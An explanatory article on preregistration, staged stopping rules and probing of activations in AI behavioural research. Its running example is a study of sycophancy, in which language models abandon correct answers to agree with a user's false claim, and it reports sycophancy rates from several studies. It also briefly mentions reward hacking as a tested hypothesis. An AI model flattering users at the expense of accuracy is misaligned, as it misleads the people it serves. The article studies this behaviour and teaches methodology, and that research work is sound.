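# Preregistration and staged stopping rules in AI behavioural research

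## Behavioural tests, activations and preregistration: the background

Preregistration means making a dated record of a study's hypotheses, methods, analyses and decision rules before the data they govern exist. A staged stopping rule extends this to a study with several parts. The researchers set gates, decision points with criteria fixed in advance, and the result at each gate determines whether they run the next part or stop. Researchers in medicine and psychology developed preregistration for experiments on people, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that experiments on AI systems need it too. Researchers who test a model's behaviour can often also record the numbers inside the model, easily and in very large quantities, and search them for a result when the behaviour shows nothing. Psychologists using questionnaires don't face this complication.

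### An experiment on a language model

When a user asks a chatbot a factual question and suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X"), the model often agrees, even though it answers the same question correctly without the hint. Researchers call this sycophancy. A study might test whether the phrase "I am an expert in this area" raises the rate at which a model gives in to a user's false claim. That rate is the behavioural endpoint, the measured property of the model's outputs that the hypothesis is about.

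To find out, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the phrase, runs the model on all of them, scores the answers and compares the two rates. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) did this with 14 models, some 42,000 trivia and science questions and 21 wordings of the user's opinion, including the expert phrase. Each question was asked without an opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one.

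A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Choosing tokens at random according to these probabilities gives different answers on different runs, while always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding) gives the same answer nearly every time. Seo and colleagues used greedy decoding, and five repeat runs on 268 questions produced identical outputs. They scored answers by plain string matching, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it.

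The rate also needs a denominator. A model cannot abandon an answer it never knew, so Seo and colleagues took only the questions that a model got right when asked plainly, and defined the sycophancy rate as the share of those that it got wrong once the user had stated a false opinion. The rate averaged 0.195 over nine topics. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, by Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), the choice of denominator nearly doubles the rate. When the user responded with polite doubt, Gemma-3-4B swapped a correct answer for a wrong one on 21% of all questions, or about 40% of the questions it had first answered correctly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter denominator, which includes a question only if the model also keeps its correct answer when the answer options change places. With that denominator, the rate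 under pushback without any content ranged from 0.8% in one model to 38.6% in another.

Seo and colleagues found that accuracy changed by at most 0.02 depending on whether the user claimed expertise in the subject, in another subject or none at all. Other wordings had a much larger effect. When the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" think the answer is, accuracy fell 0.29 below its level on the bare question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had already found the same pattern in seven older models in *When Truth Is Overridden*. Those models agreed with a user's false opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and the user's claimed expertise changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 percentage points.

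*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) reports the opposite result on medical licensing questions. A wrong hint from a board-certified physician lowered one model's accuracy to 15%, while the same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. The results probably differ because the expert in this study is a third person, not the user. In the data of Seo and colleagues, too, an unnamed expert's opinion lowered accuracy by 0.16, more than any other wording except "we think". Still, nobody could have been sure of the answer beforehand, so the question is a fair one to register.

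Current models still show this behaviour. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often a model adopts a user's suggestion when it conflicts with the model's own answer. On a mix of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time.

### Chance, error and power

Suppose the model gives in on 20% of the questions without the phrase and on 23% with it. The difference may be due to chance, because even under greedy decoding, another set of questions would have given slightly different rates.

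The null hypothesis is the assumption that the phrase makes no difference. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one in the data. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers choose a threshold beforehand, commonly 0.05, and claim an effect only when the p-value falls below it. If there is no effect, claiming one is a false positive, and the threshold caps how often this happens in a single planned test. Missing an effect that exists is a false negative.

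Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Suppose the phrase raises the rate from 20% to 25%. If each condition uses its own set of 200 questions, a test at the 0.05 threshold has a power of about 22%, so it would miss the effect almost four times in five. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,100 questions per condition. Using the same questions in both conditions usually reduces the number needed, because differences in question difficulty then affect both conditions equally.

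A registered behavioural test that does not meet its criterion yields a behavioural null. A null does not by itself prove that the effect is absent, and with 200 questions it is very weak evidence of absence. It can also occur because the model did not take in the manipulation. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the audience made hardly any difference. To guard against a failed manipulation, they checked separately that the models had understood the instruction and could act on it.

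### Activations and probes

All of this concerns outputs. Seo and colleagues list as a limitation that outputs cannot reveal what a model represents internally when it follows or resists a user, and they name examining the model's internal representations as the next step.

A model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors by adding to them, drawing on earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and the vector that the layers successively update at each token is the residual stream. Activation capture means recording such vectors at chosen layers and token positions while the model processes an input, using a few lines of code known as a hook. Many researchers record activations at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the beginning of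 its answer from that position. Capture requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can do it with openly released models such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen, but generally not with commercial models accessed over the internet.

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a label from captured activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) names Alain and Bengio (2017) as an early and influential source of the method. In its usual linear form for a yes-or-no label, the probe computes

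$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the captured vector, *w* holds one weight for each number in it, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In a model of 7 billion parameters, according to Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a probe on one token at one layer has 3,584 weights.

In the running example, a researcher might give the model 2,000 prompts containing false claims and record the last-token vector at a middle layer. The researcher labels each prompt 1 if the model gave in and 0 if it did not, then fits *w* and *b* on 1,500 of the prompts and measures the probe's accuracy on the other 500. Nobody knows beforehand which layer will work, so a common method, used for instance in *LUMOS* (2026), is to train a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on a development set, a batch of examples reserved for such choices.

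Probes of this kind can be very accurate. Genadi and colleagues trained them to tell sycophantic from steadfast responses and reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15 of Gemma-3. Such accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the label, but as both *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *What do your logits know?* (2026) stress, it does not establish that the model uses that information. Genadi and colleagues encountered this problem with probes on the model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every token separately), which peaked at 97.3% accuracy. When they tried to make the model steadier by pushing the activations along the direction that such a probe had learned, the model's accuracy after the user's challenge was 39.6%, compared with 42.6% without intervention. Directions from a few attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens,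 raised it to 53.6%.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect, or at a different layer or token. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a negative probe result as weak evidence of absence. It also holds that a positive result is meaningful only when compared with a control that the researchers have declared.

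### Forking paths and the case for a dated plan

Psychologists had trouble with flexible measurement long before AI researchers began training probes. Most decisions in a study, such as when to stop collecting data, which outliers to drop and which subgroup to look at, have several defensible answers. This latitude is called researcher degrees of freedom. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* shows that even five decisions with five reasonable options each allow 5⁵ = 3,125 different analyses of one dataset. These branching choices are known as a garden of forking paths. A researcher who makes them while looking at the data, choosing whichever option improves the result, will tend to arrive at a finding whether or not the effect is real, and may do so in good faith. P-hacking is a cruder version, in which a researcher tries analyses until the p-value drops below the threshold and reports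 only the one that worked. Kerr (1998) described a related habit, hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, in which a researcher fits the hypothesis to the data and then presents it as if it had come first.

The same chapter describes a trial of a mathematics app for children that shows how hard this is to judge from outside. Families were randomly assigned to an app group or a reading group, so the most direct test was to compare the two groups. The published figure instead compared families by how often they used the app, and the frequent users' children had gained more. When another researcher used the open data to compare the two groups, he found no significant effect. The original team may have planned to analyse by usage all along, but readers can't tell without a dated plan.

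The scale of the problem became clear in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration repeated a large set of published psychology studies. According to Vaccaro, 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, but 36% of the replications did.

Medicine already had a partial remedy in clinical trial registries. *Practical Routes to Preregistration*, by Binney, Smith and colleagues, explains that these began as a way for doctors and prospective participants to find ongoing trials. People soon noticed that a public record of the plan also made selective reporting easier to catch. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 a large group of medical journals decided to stop publishing unregistered trials. Psychology followed roughly a decade later with general-purpose sites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, where a researcher uploads a plan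 and receives a timestamped copy.

Researchers who register a plan can still run unplanned analyses. The plan separates confirmatory analyses, which test a rule fixed before seeing the data, from exploratory ones, which the researchers chose freely and which yield hypotheses for a later study. However, no one has to approve the plan, and Binney and colleagues warn that registered plans vary widely in quality and that few journals require anyone to compare the paper with the plan.

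Registered Reports close much of that gap. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it. Reviewers judge the introduction and methods before data collection starts. If they are satisfied, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the outcome, provided the authors follow the agreed methods. In exchange, the journal can ask for a test that would make a null result informative. *Cortex* requires a power of 0.9 at a significance threshold of 0.02, which in the example above, with different questions in the two conditions, means about 1,800 questions per condition.

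### What a probe offers after a behavioural null

Now suppose the researcher registered the expert-phrase experiment, ran it with enough questions, and found no difference. The activations from every prompt are saved on disk, but the registered plan covered only the behavioural test.

Researchers can probe a model's activations in many ways. Genadi and colleagues probed the residual stream, the MLP blocks and the attention heads separately, and a 7-billion-parameter model may have 28 layers. Researchers also choose the label that the probe predicts. Genadi and colleagues used whether the model gives in, Wu and Wei used whether the user's claim is false, and Joswin and colleagues used which answer is correct. The label could also be whether the expert phrase was in the prompt. Three kinds of component, 28 layers, five token positions, four labels and a choice between a linear and a non-linear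 probe give 3,360 possible analyses. Prompt wording, model choice and the other decisions specific to language models multiply that number further.

Some of these are almost bound to succeed. *Excess Separability* notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property computable from the input, and the presence of a phrase in the prompt is very easy to compute. A probe that distinguishes prompts with the expert phrase from prompts without it would therefore tell us very little about sycophancy, yet researchers could cite it to say that "the model internally represents the user's expertise", which sounds like a discovery. Even with a less trivial label, the probe may be detecting only the prompt's wording. Wu and Wei built new datasets partly because the labels in many public safety datasets can be predicted from the text alone.

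Researchers can also adjust their interpretation to fit the result. After finding that claimed expertise barely changed behaviour, Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors for beginners, intermediates and experts at a late layer. The three groups largely overlapped, and the researchers concluded that claimed expertise has little effect because the models do not encode it. That reading is reasonable, but if the groups had separated cleanly, a paper could have reported that models encode expertise but do not use it, which would have sounded at least as interesting. Unless researchers write down beforehand which internal result would count against the hypothesis, they can present either result as the main finding.

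A similar problem arises in brain imaging. In 2009 Bennett, Miller and Wolford deliberately exploited the flexibility of a standard scanning analysis, left out the usual correction for multiple comparisons, and found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

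## When a behavioural null should end the study, and when it should not

Researchers should decide whether the saved activations are worth probing after a null based mostly on what they hypothesised. A probe and a behavioural test measure different things, so a positive result from one doesn't make up for a negative result from the other.

### Behaviour, encoding and use

Saying that a user's statement of expertise "affects" a model could mean several things. The behavioural claim is that the model gives in more often when the prompt includes that statement. The encoding claim is that the model's activations carry information such as whether the user claimed expertise. The causal claim is that this information changes the answer.

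Researchers can support the behavioural claim by comparing outputs, and the encoding claim with a probe that beats simple baselines. For the causal claim, they have to change the information inside the model and see whether the output changes with it. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) did this for grammatical features in the Pythia models. In the largest model tested, swapping activations along a linear probe's direction shifted the predicted words substantially, with an average log odds ratio of 3.42 (0 means no effect). Swapping along a direction from linear discriminant analysis, which is also trained on labelled examples, gave only 0.27.

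A study with one behavioural test and one probe has four possible outcomes. The table gives the strongest claim each outcome supports, assuming the behavioural test had enough power and any probe signal beat its baselines.

| | Probe signal found | No probe signal found |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural effect found | The model behaves differently and its activations carry the probed information. Whether the information causes the behaviour remains open until someone intervenes on it. | The model behaves differently. The probe did not find the information at the layers and tokens examined. |
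| No behavioural effect found | The activations carry the probed information. The study has no evidence that the information affects the behaviour. | Neither measurement found anything. This is evidence of absence only for effects and signals that the two could have detected. |

If a model's outputs differ, its activations must differ somewhere, since the model computes its outputs from them. A probe may still miss the difference because it reads the wrong activations or tests for information unrelated to the change. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that a model solved at the first attempt from 58.0% to 61.3%, but a probe for reasoning errors gave nearly identical results at all 13 training checkpoints. The probe's best score was an AUROC of 0.833, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random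 negative one (0.5 is chance).

As a positive control, the researchers used the same pipeline to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the output token, where it should find a difference. It reached an AUROC of 0.93. The pipeline can therefore detect changes from training, at least at the output, which makes the null result at the reasoning steps more informative than an unexplained failure would be.

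### Why a claim about conduct needs a behavioural test

The expert-phrase hypothesis is about behaviour, so if a well-powered test finds that the model does not give in more often, no pattern in the activations can show that it did. At most, a probe could show that the model encodes something relevant, which is weak evidence for a claim about behaviour because neural networks encode a great deal that they do not use.

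Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by deliberately making a property useless. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they extracted the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tracking tense cannot help a network trained only on these pairs, because tense never varies. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense using new sentences.

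In one architecture, the probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from the network that did not need it and 82.9% from the comparison network. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers repeated this with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Across four architectures and three properties, making the property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

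Much of the information came from the networks' initial pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense varied in training. In another test, with artificial strings, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the inputs. The network's task did not depend on that letter, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Apparently a network can keep information that its task does not require, perhaps simply because nothing in training removes it.

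These were small networks of an older design. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, to test more directly whether the model used it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final vectors, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier could do little better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

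A probe could predict whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing the most common label. Deleting this information did not reduce the model's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe could predict part of speech with 92.3% accuracy, but deleting that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the damage came from losing part of speech specifically. A model can therefore depend much more on one property than another, even when a probe can predict both accurately.

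The phrase-boundary result comes from an experiment in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. The researchers also suggest that earlier layers might process phrase boundaries, so that the final layer no longer needs them. The result therefore shows only that the information was unused at that layer and for that task. Still, the probe's accuracy did not predict this difference, since it was nearly the same whether deletion had no effect or did slight harm.

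Elazar and colleagues reason that a model can't use information that a probe can't recover, and Ravichander and colleagues write that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. A model can't use information it doesn't have, but *Excess Separability* cautions that a failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its investigators randomised only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug, so by the surrogate measure the treatment was working. In the main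 results, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. A probe score used in place of behaviour is also a surrogate, and often nobody has checked whether it changes with the behaviour.

### Hypotheses that predict silence

The argument for testing behaviour first assumes that the hypothesis predicts a behavioural effect, but some hypotheses predict a null. A model that does not express what it knows, or that underperforms when tested, will look like a model that lacks the knowledge or ability. A rule that ends the study at a behavioural null would make such hypotheses untestable.

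Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, show how to test a claim of this kind without letting the probe win by default. They define knowledge of a question *q* as the share of answer pairs, one correct and one incorrect, in which a scoring method puts the correct answer higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})]$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs, *a* is a correct answer, *ã* is an incorrect one, *S* is the score, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score yields a higher average *K* than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

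The researchers applied this to three open models and about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, used a language model to mark them, and trained a linear probe on separate questions to supply the internal score. On average, *K* was 40% higher in relative terms for the probe than for the external scores. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

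Here the behavioural null is part of the hypothesis. The test of it is fair because the same formula measures both the probe and the outputs, and the gap between them could have been zero. The result also affects behaviour, since accuracy was 12% higher in relative terms than with greedy decoding when Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers.

Some doubts remain. The definition covers every possible external score, but the study tried only three, so a better way of questioning the model might close part of the gap. The probe also learned from some 2,000 labelled questions and might have picked up regularities about which answers tend to be right. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested two open models and could only partly confirm earlier findings that activations encode whether a statement is true. They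 also found it hard to extend those findings to text written by a language model, though this may be less of a concern for Gekhman and colleagues, who worked with model-written answers from the start.

Information can also appear in a model before the model can use it. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as reversing a string of digits and probed them throughout training. At the last checkpoint before an 85-million-parameter model learned to reverse five digits, it got none of the test strings right, but a probe extracted the correct token 77% of the time.

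Part of this gap is an artefact of scoring, because the model had to get the whole string right, while the probe had to get only one token right at a time. If each of five digits independently had a 77% chance of being right, all five would be right about 27% of the time. Billa also cautions that a probe can score highly on some of the tasks even when the model's weights are random. The hypothesis does have the advantage of predicting that the missing behaviour will appear later in training, as it did in 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size.

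For hypotheses like these, the internal measurement is the primary one, and researchers have to register it as such. *Before the Choice* (2026) did this to test whether a model represents an option it does not choose, and reported that the registered probe failed its test.

### What the researchers predicted in writing

The meaning of a behavioural null followed by a positive probe depends on whether the researchers predicted that combination in writing beforehand. If they did, the probe tests their hypothesis, provided that the plan also specified which probe result would have counted against it. If they predicted a behavioural effect, they have their answer and the confirmatory part of the study is over. They may still probe the activations as an exploratory analysis, but what they find can't support the original claim.

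A reader can tell from the date of a prediction how many other results the researchers could have presented as a success. A success from one probe fixed in advance is much better evidence than the best result from 3,360 possible analyses. The activations are the same whenever somebody writes down the prediction, and an unexpected signal may still be real.

Preregistering a prediction does not help if too many results would confirm it. If a plan counts a behavioural effect as confirmation, and also counts a probe signal without a behavioural effect as confirmation of "hidden" sensitivity, few results could count against the hypothesis. The plan for the expert-phrase study would need to commit to one of two predictions. The first is that the phrase raises the rate at which the model gives in, in which case a null from an adequate test would end the study. The second is that the model encodes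 the claim of expertise without acting on it. Supporting this prediction would require a probe that detects more than the words of the phrase, and evidence that the behavioural effect is negligible, which a non-significant difference alone does not provide.

### A model with a broken tool

In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) report a result that raises the question of when a behavioural null should end a study. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 50 tasks that required a command-line tool, and rigged the tool to return an error every time. Once the model had tried at least five times and its uncertainty about the next token had risen, they inserted a message. They ran each task under six conditions, for 300 episodes in all.

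| Message | Episodes abandoned | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 33.2 |
| Technical, impersonal | 8% | 33.4 |
| Technical, first person | 12% | 32.7 |
| Reassuring, first person | 36% | 26.7 |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 14% | 31.0 |
| Reassuring first-person message with its words shuffled | 8% | 33.3 |

The reassuring messages acknowledged the difficulty, told the model it was not at fault and allowed it to stop. The first-person version included "You can stop if you want", and the impersonal one "The option to stop is available".

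Santana and Vico also applied eight linear probes for emotions such as "desperate", "calm" and "resigned", which they had trained on 10,000 short stories. They report that the impersonal reassuring message matched the first-person one on seven of the eight. The "resigned" score, for example, was 1.24 and 1.20 in these two conditions and 0.63 after the impersonal technical notice. But behaviour after the impersonal reassurance stayed near baseline. They conclude that reassurance alone creates a "relational state" in the model, and that the first-person wording turns this state into action.

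The behavioural claim about the first-person message is well supported for this model and these texts. The message led to more abandonment than the impersonal version, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Santana and Vico themselves point out that this message also gave more direct permission to stop, which might explain the difference.

The evidence for an internal state that fails to reach behaviour is much weaker. The model abandoned 7 of 50 episodes after the impersonal reassurance and 4 of 50 without a message, which is not a significant difference. Treating the two groups as independent gives a 95% interval of about −6 to +18 percentage points for the difference, so a sizeable effect is still possible. The probe match is also looser than "seven of eight" suggests. On the "desperate" probe, the impersonal reassurance scored 0.17, about halfway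 between the first-person reassurance (−0.08) and the impersonal technical notice (0.40).

The researchers did not predict the match either. They had registered four possible outcomes for how the style and content of the message would combine, but their central prediction was that the combination of reassurance and first person would stand apart both internally and in behaviour. If the impersonal message produces the same internal profile, that counts against the internal half of the prediction. The finding is exploratory, and without an intervention on the activations, the word "converts" is unsupported. The finding does support a claim about encoding, namely that after a coherent reassuring message, the activations score differently on probes trained on emotional stories. The shuffled message did not produce the same profile, so the individual words alone do not explain it. The probes might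 still be responding to the message's meaning, which any competent model has to encode to process the message.

The same study had another behavioural null. Its first hypothesis concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets around a task instead of solving it, but the rate was close to zero in every condition. Santana and Vico reported this openly, then reframed the hypothesis as one about persistence, which the data supported. The persistence result may well be right, but it too is exploratory, because they revised the hypothesis after seeing the null.

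### From behaviour to mechanism

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) found a large, reliable behavioural effect before they probed the model for its mechanism. They told Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, to maximise its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points. Some prompts attached a described pain to choosing 3, and others attached a described pleasure to choosing 2. With neither, the model chose 3 in all 50 trials. When 3 came with pain described on a numerical scale, the model chose it in none of 498 valid trials.

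Probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, in some cases from the first layer. This result is unimpressive because every prompt contains the word "pain" or the word "pleasure", and the researchers scored the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to. Their baseline, which used only word counts, scored 0.741, compared with 1.00 for the probes. Word counts should be enough to separate these prompts perfectly, so the gap probably reflects how the researchers fitted the baseline and not anything deeper in the model.

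The interventions are more informative. Bianco and Shiller shifted the layer 15 activations along the direction from average pain to average pleasure and measured the model's preference for "2" over "3" as the difference between the two tokens' scores. The preference started at 1.25. Small shifts barely changed it, and very large ones changed it by only +0.94 in one direction and −1.56 in the other. Equally large shifts along a control direction, chosen because it must change the preference, changed it by 50 or more. Deleting the pain-pleasure component lowered the preference by 0.125. Perfect decodability did not predict how small these effects would be. This is some evidence that the direction can influence the choice, but it falls well short of showing that the model's avoidance of pain depends on it.

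The same experiments also produced a behavioural null alongside a positive probe result. The model gave up a point for pleasure in 486 of 497 valid trials when the intensity was given as a number, but in only one of 400 when it was given as a verbal label, from "extremely mild" upwards. A probe could still decode the intensity of the verbal labels from the activations. At the best layer in each part of the network, the rank correlation between decoded and actual intensity was between 0.83 and 0.86, though over only eight labels.

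Bianco and Shiller do not claim that Gemma secretly registers the pleasure and declines to act on it. Their data would not support that claim, since a model that reads "mild" and "intense" has to encode the difference somehow. The contrast between numbers and words is a good reason for another experiment. Before running it, the researchers would state what the activations should look like if the model encodes verbal intensity without using it, and which intervention should then make it choose 2.

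## How a second measurement can make a null result look positive

Suppose the researcher asks 1,100 questions with and without the expert phrase, and the model gives in on 20% without it and 21% with it. The registered test gives a null result. The researcher then trains probes on the saved activations to predict which answers the phrase changes. One probe is right on 64 of 100 test questions, where guessing would get 50, and the researcher makes this the main result of a paper about how models represent a user's expertise.

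This is measurement switching, in which a researcher sees the result of the registered measurement and then replaces that measurement with one that gives a more favourable result. If the paper presents the probe as support for the original claim about behaviour, the switch is also a rescue. Even if every number in the paper is correct, a score of 64 out of 100 could easily be luck when it is the best of many results. It would be good evidence of some signal if the researcher had planned only this probe, because chance alone produces a score that high about three times in a thousand.

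### Routes from a null to a finding

| What changes | In the expert-phrase study |
|---|---|
| Layer | The probe fails at the middle layer, so the researcher tries the other 27 and reports layer 19. |
| Token position | The last token of the prompt shows nothing, so the researcher moves to the token "expert", or averages over the whole prompt. |
| Probe type | A linear probe fails and a small neural network succeeds. |
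| Label | No probe can predict which answers the phrase changes, so the researcher predicts whether the phrase is in the prompt. |
| Metric | The model's answers don't change, so the researcher reports a small shift in the probability of the correct answer. |
| Subset | The phrase has no effect overall but seems to have one on geography questions. |
| Model | Gemma shows nothing, so the researcher repeats the study on Llama and Qwen and reports whichever works. |
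| Baseline | A probe for giving in is right 80% of the time. The researcher compares this with 50%, although always predicting "does not give in" would also score 80%. |
| Claim | "The phrase makes the model give in more often" becomes "the model represents the user's expertise". |

Most of these choices can be reasonable. The trouble starts when a disappointing result prompts the change and the paper omits the disappointing result.

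Changing the label that a probe is trained to predict is probably the most dependable way to make a null result look positive. A probe for whether the phrase is present will succeed trivially. A probe for whether the model gives in will also often succeed, because the model computes its answer from the same activations, but it would succeed equally well if the phrase had no effect. The hypothesis is about whether adding the phrase changes the answer to a given question, and the activations may contain nothing that predicts this.

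The change of claim is easier to miss because none of the numbers change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the study of neural networks, calls this an estimand/claim mismatch, meaning that the researchers measured one quantity and made a claim about another. In the expert-phrase study, a word like "sensitive" could hide the change, because a title such as "Language models are sensitive to claimed expertise" fits both the behavioural hypothesis that failed and the encoding claim that replaced it.

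### Two chances at a 5% threshold

Suppose the phrase has no effect and the activations contain nothing relevant either. The behavioural test still has a 5% chance of a false positive. In the other 95% of cases the researcher turns to a probe, which has its own 5% chance if its errors are independent of the first test's. The chance of a false positive somewhere is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. For *m* independent tests at threshold α, it is

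$$P = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

A researcher who probes every second layer of a 34-layer model runs 17 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Testing nine topics separately would give a 37% chance. Running all 3,360 possible analyses counted earlier would make at least one false positive practically certain, with about 168 expected.

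Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated this kind of flexibility for psychology experiments. They generated 15,000 datasets with no real effect and 20 participants per condition, then counted how often at least one permitted analysis was significant at the 5% level. When the researcher could test either of two outcome measures correlated at 0.5, or their average, the rate rose to 9.5%. When the researcher could also add ten participants per condition if the first result was not significant, and choose whether to control for gender, the rate was 30.9%. Also allowing the researcher to drop one of three conditions raised it to 60.7%.

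"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a false positive from an experiment with real people. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33. The full account of the experiment also mentions 34 students, a third song, about a dozen other questions, and a check of the results after roughly every ten participants.

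The same thing can happen on a larger scale with neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with an untrained BERT model, whose weights were random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether many components of its activations at each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and some of the correlations were statistically significant. They expect a standard correction to remove these false positives.

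### Outcome switching in medical trials

The simulations show what flexibility can do, but not how often researchers use it. In medicine, where trials have had public registries for two decades, *COMPare* (2019), by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the outcomes its investigators had specified before the trial began, and found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 of them (87%). The papers correctly reported 74 of 97 primary outcomes (76.3%). They also added 365 outcomes that were not in the plan, an average of 5.4 per trial, without saying so.

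Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Some editors objected to the whole project. *COMPare* records one objection that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", because investigators often learn during a trial that a planned outcome was a poor choice. That is true, but the project already counted any openly declared change as correct reporting. Goldacre and colleagues followed the same rule when they added two outcomes late and stated that these were not in their protocol.

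The figures don't show why the investigators made the changes. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found eight studies of how switching outcomes affected significance. In those studies, switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. An audit like this also requires registered outcomes.

### The best of 17 layers

Choosing the best layer also inflates the score. On 100 balanced test items with no signal, a probe's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The largest of 17 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer should reach about 59%, which is the lowest score that would be significant in a one-sided test of a single planned probe.

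A larger test set reduces the inflation. With 500 items, the best of 17 layers would average 54%, but the score needed for significance also falls, so the chance of a false positive stays the same. With 100 items, the best of 3,360 independent analyses would average about 68%, which is higher than the 64% that looked convincing at first.

These figures hold only if the tests are independent, but each layer builds on the vectors from the one before, so the errors of probes on neighbouring layers overlap heavily. If all 17 layers were identical, the 17 tests would amount to one, with a false positive rate of 5%. The true rate lies between 5% and 58%. Simmons and colleagues make the same point about questionnaires, where measuring two outcomes produces more false positives when the outcomes are less correlated.

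The problem can be large despite the correlation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reanalysed published layer-by-layer scores for 15 models and estimated between 4.0 and 44.5 effectively independent layers per model. At a 5% threshold, this gives a false positive rate of 19% to 90%. In the median model, picking the best layer accounted for 30% of the reported score. The study's main conclusion, that the score rises with model size, held after the correction, with the correlation falling only from 0.600 to 0.561. Changing the label or model probably adds more independent chances of a false positive than moving to the next layer.

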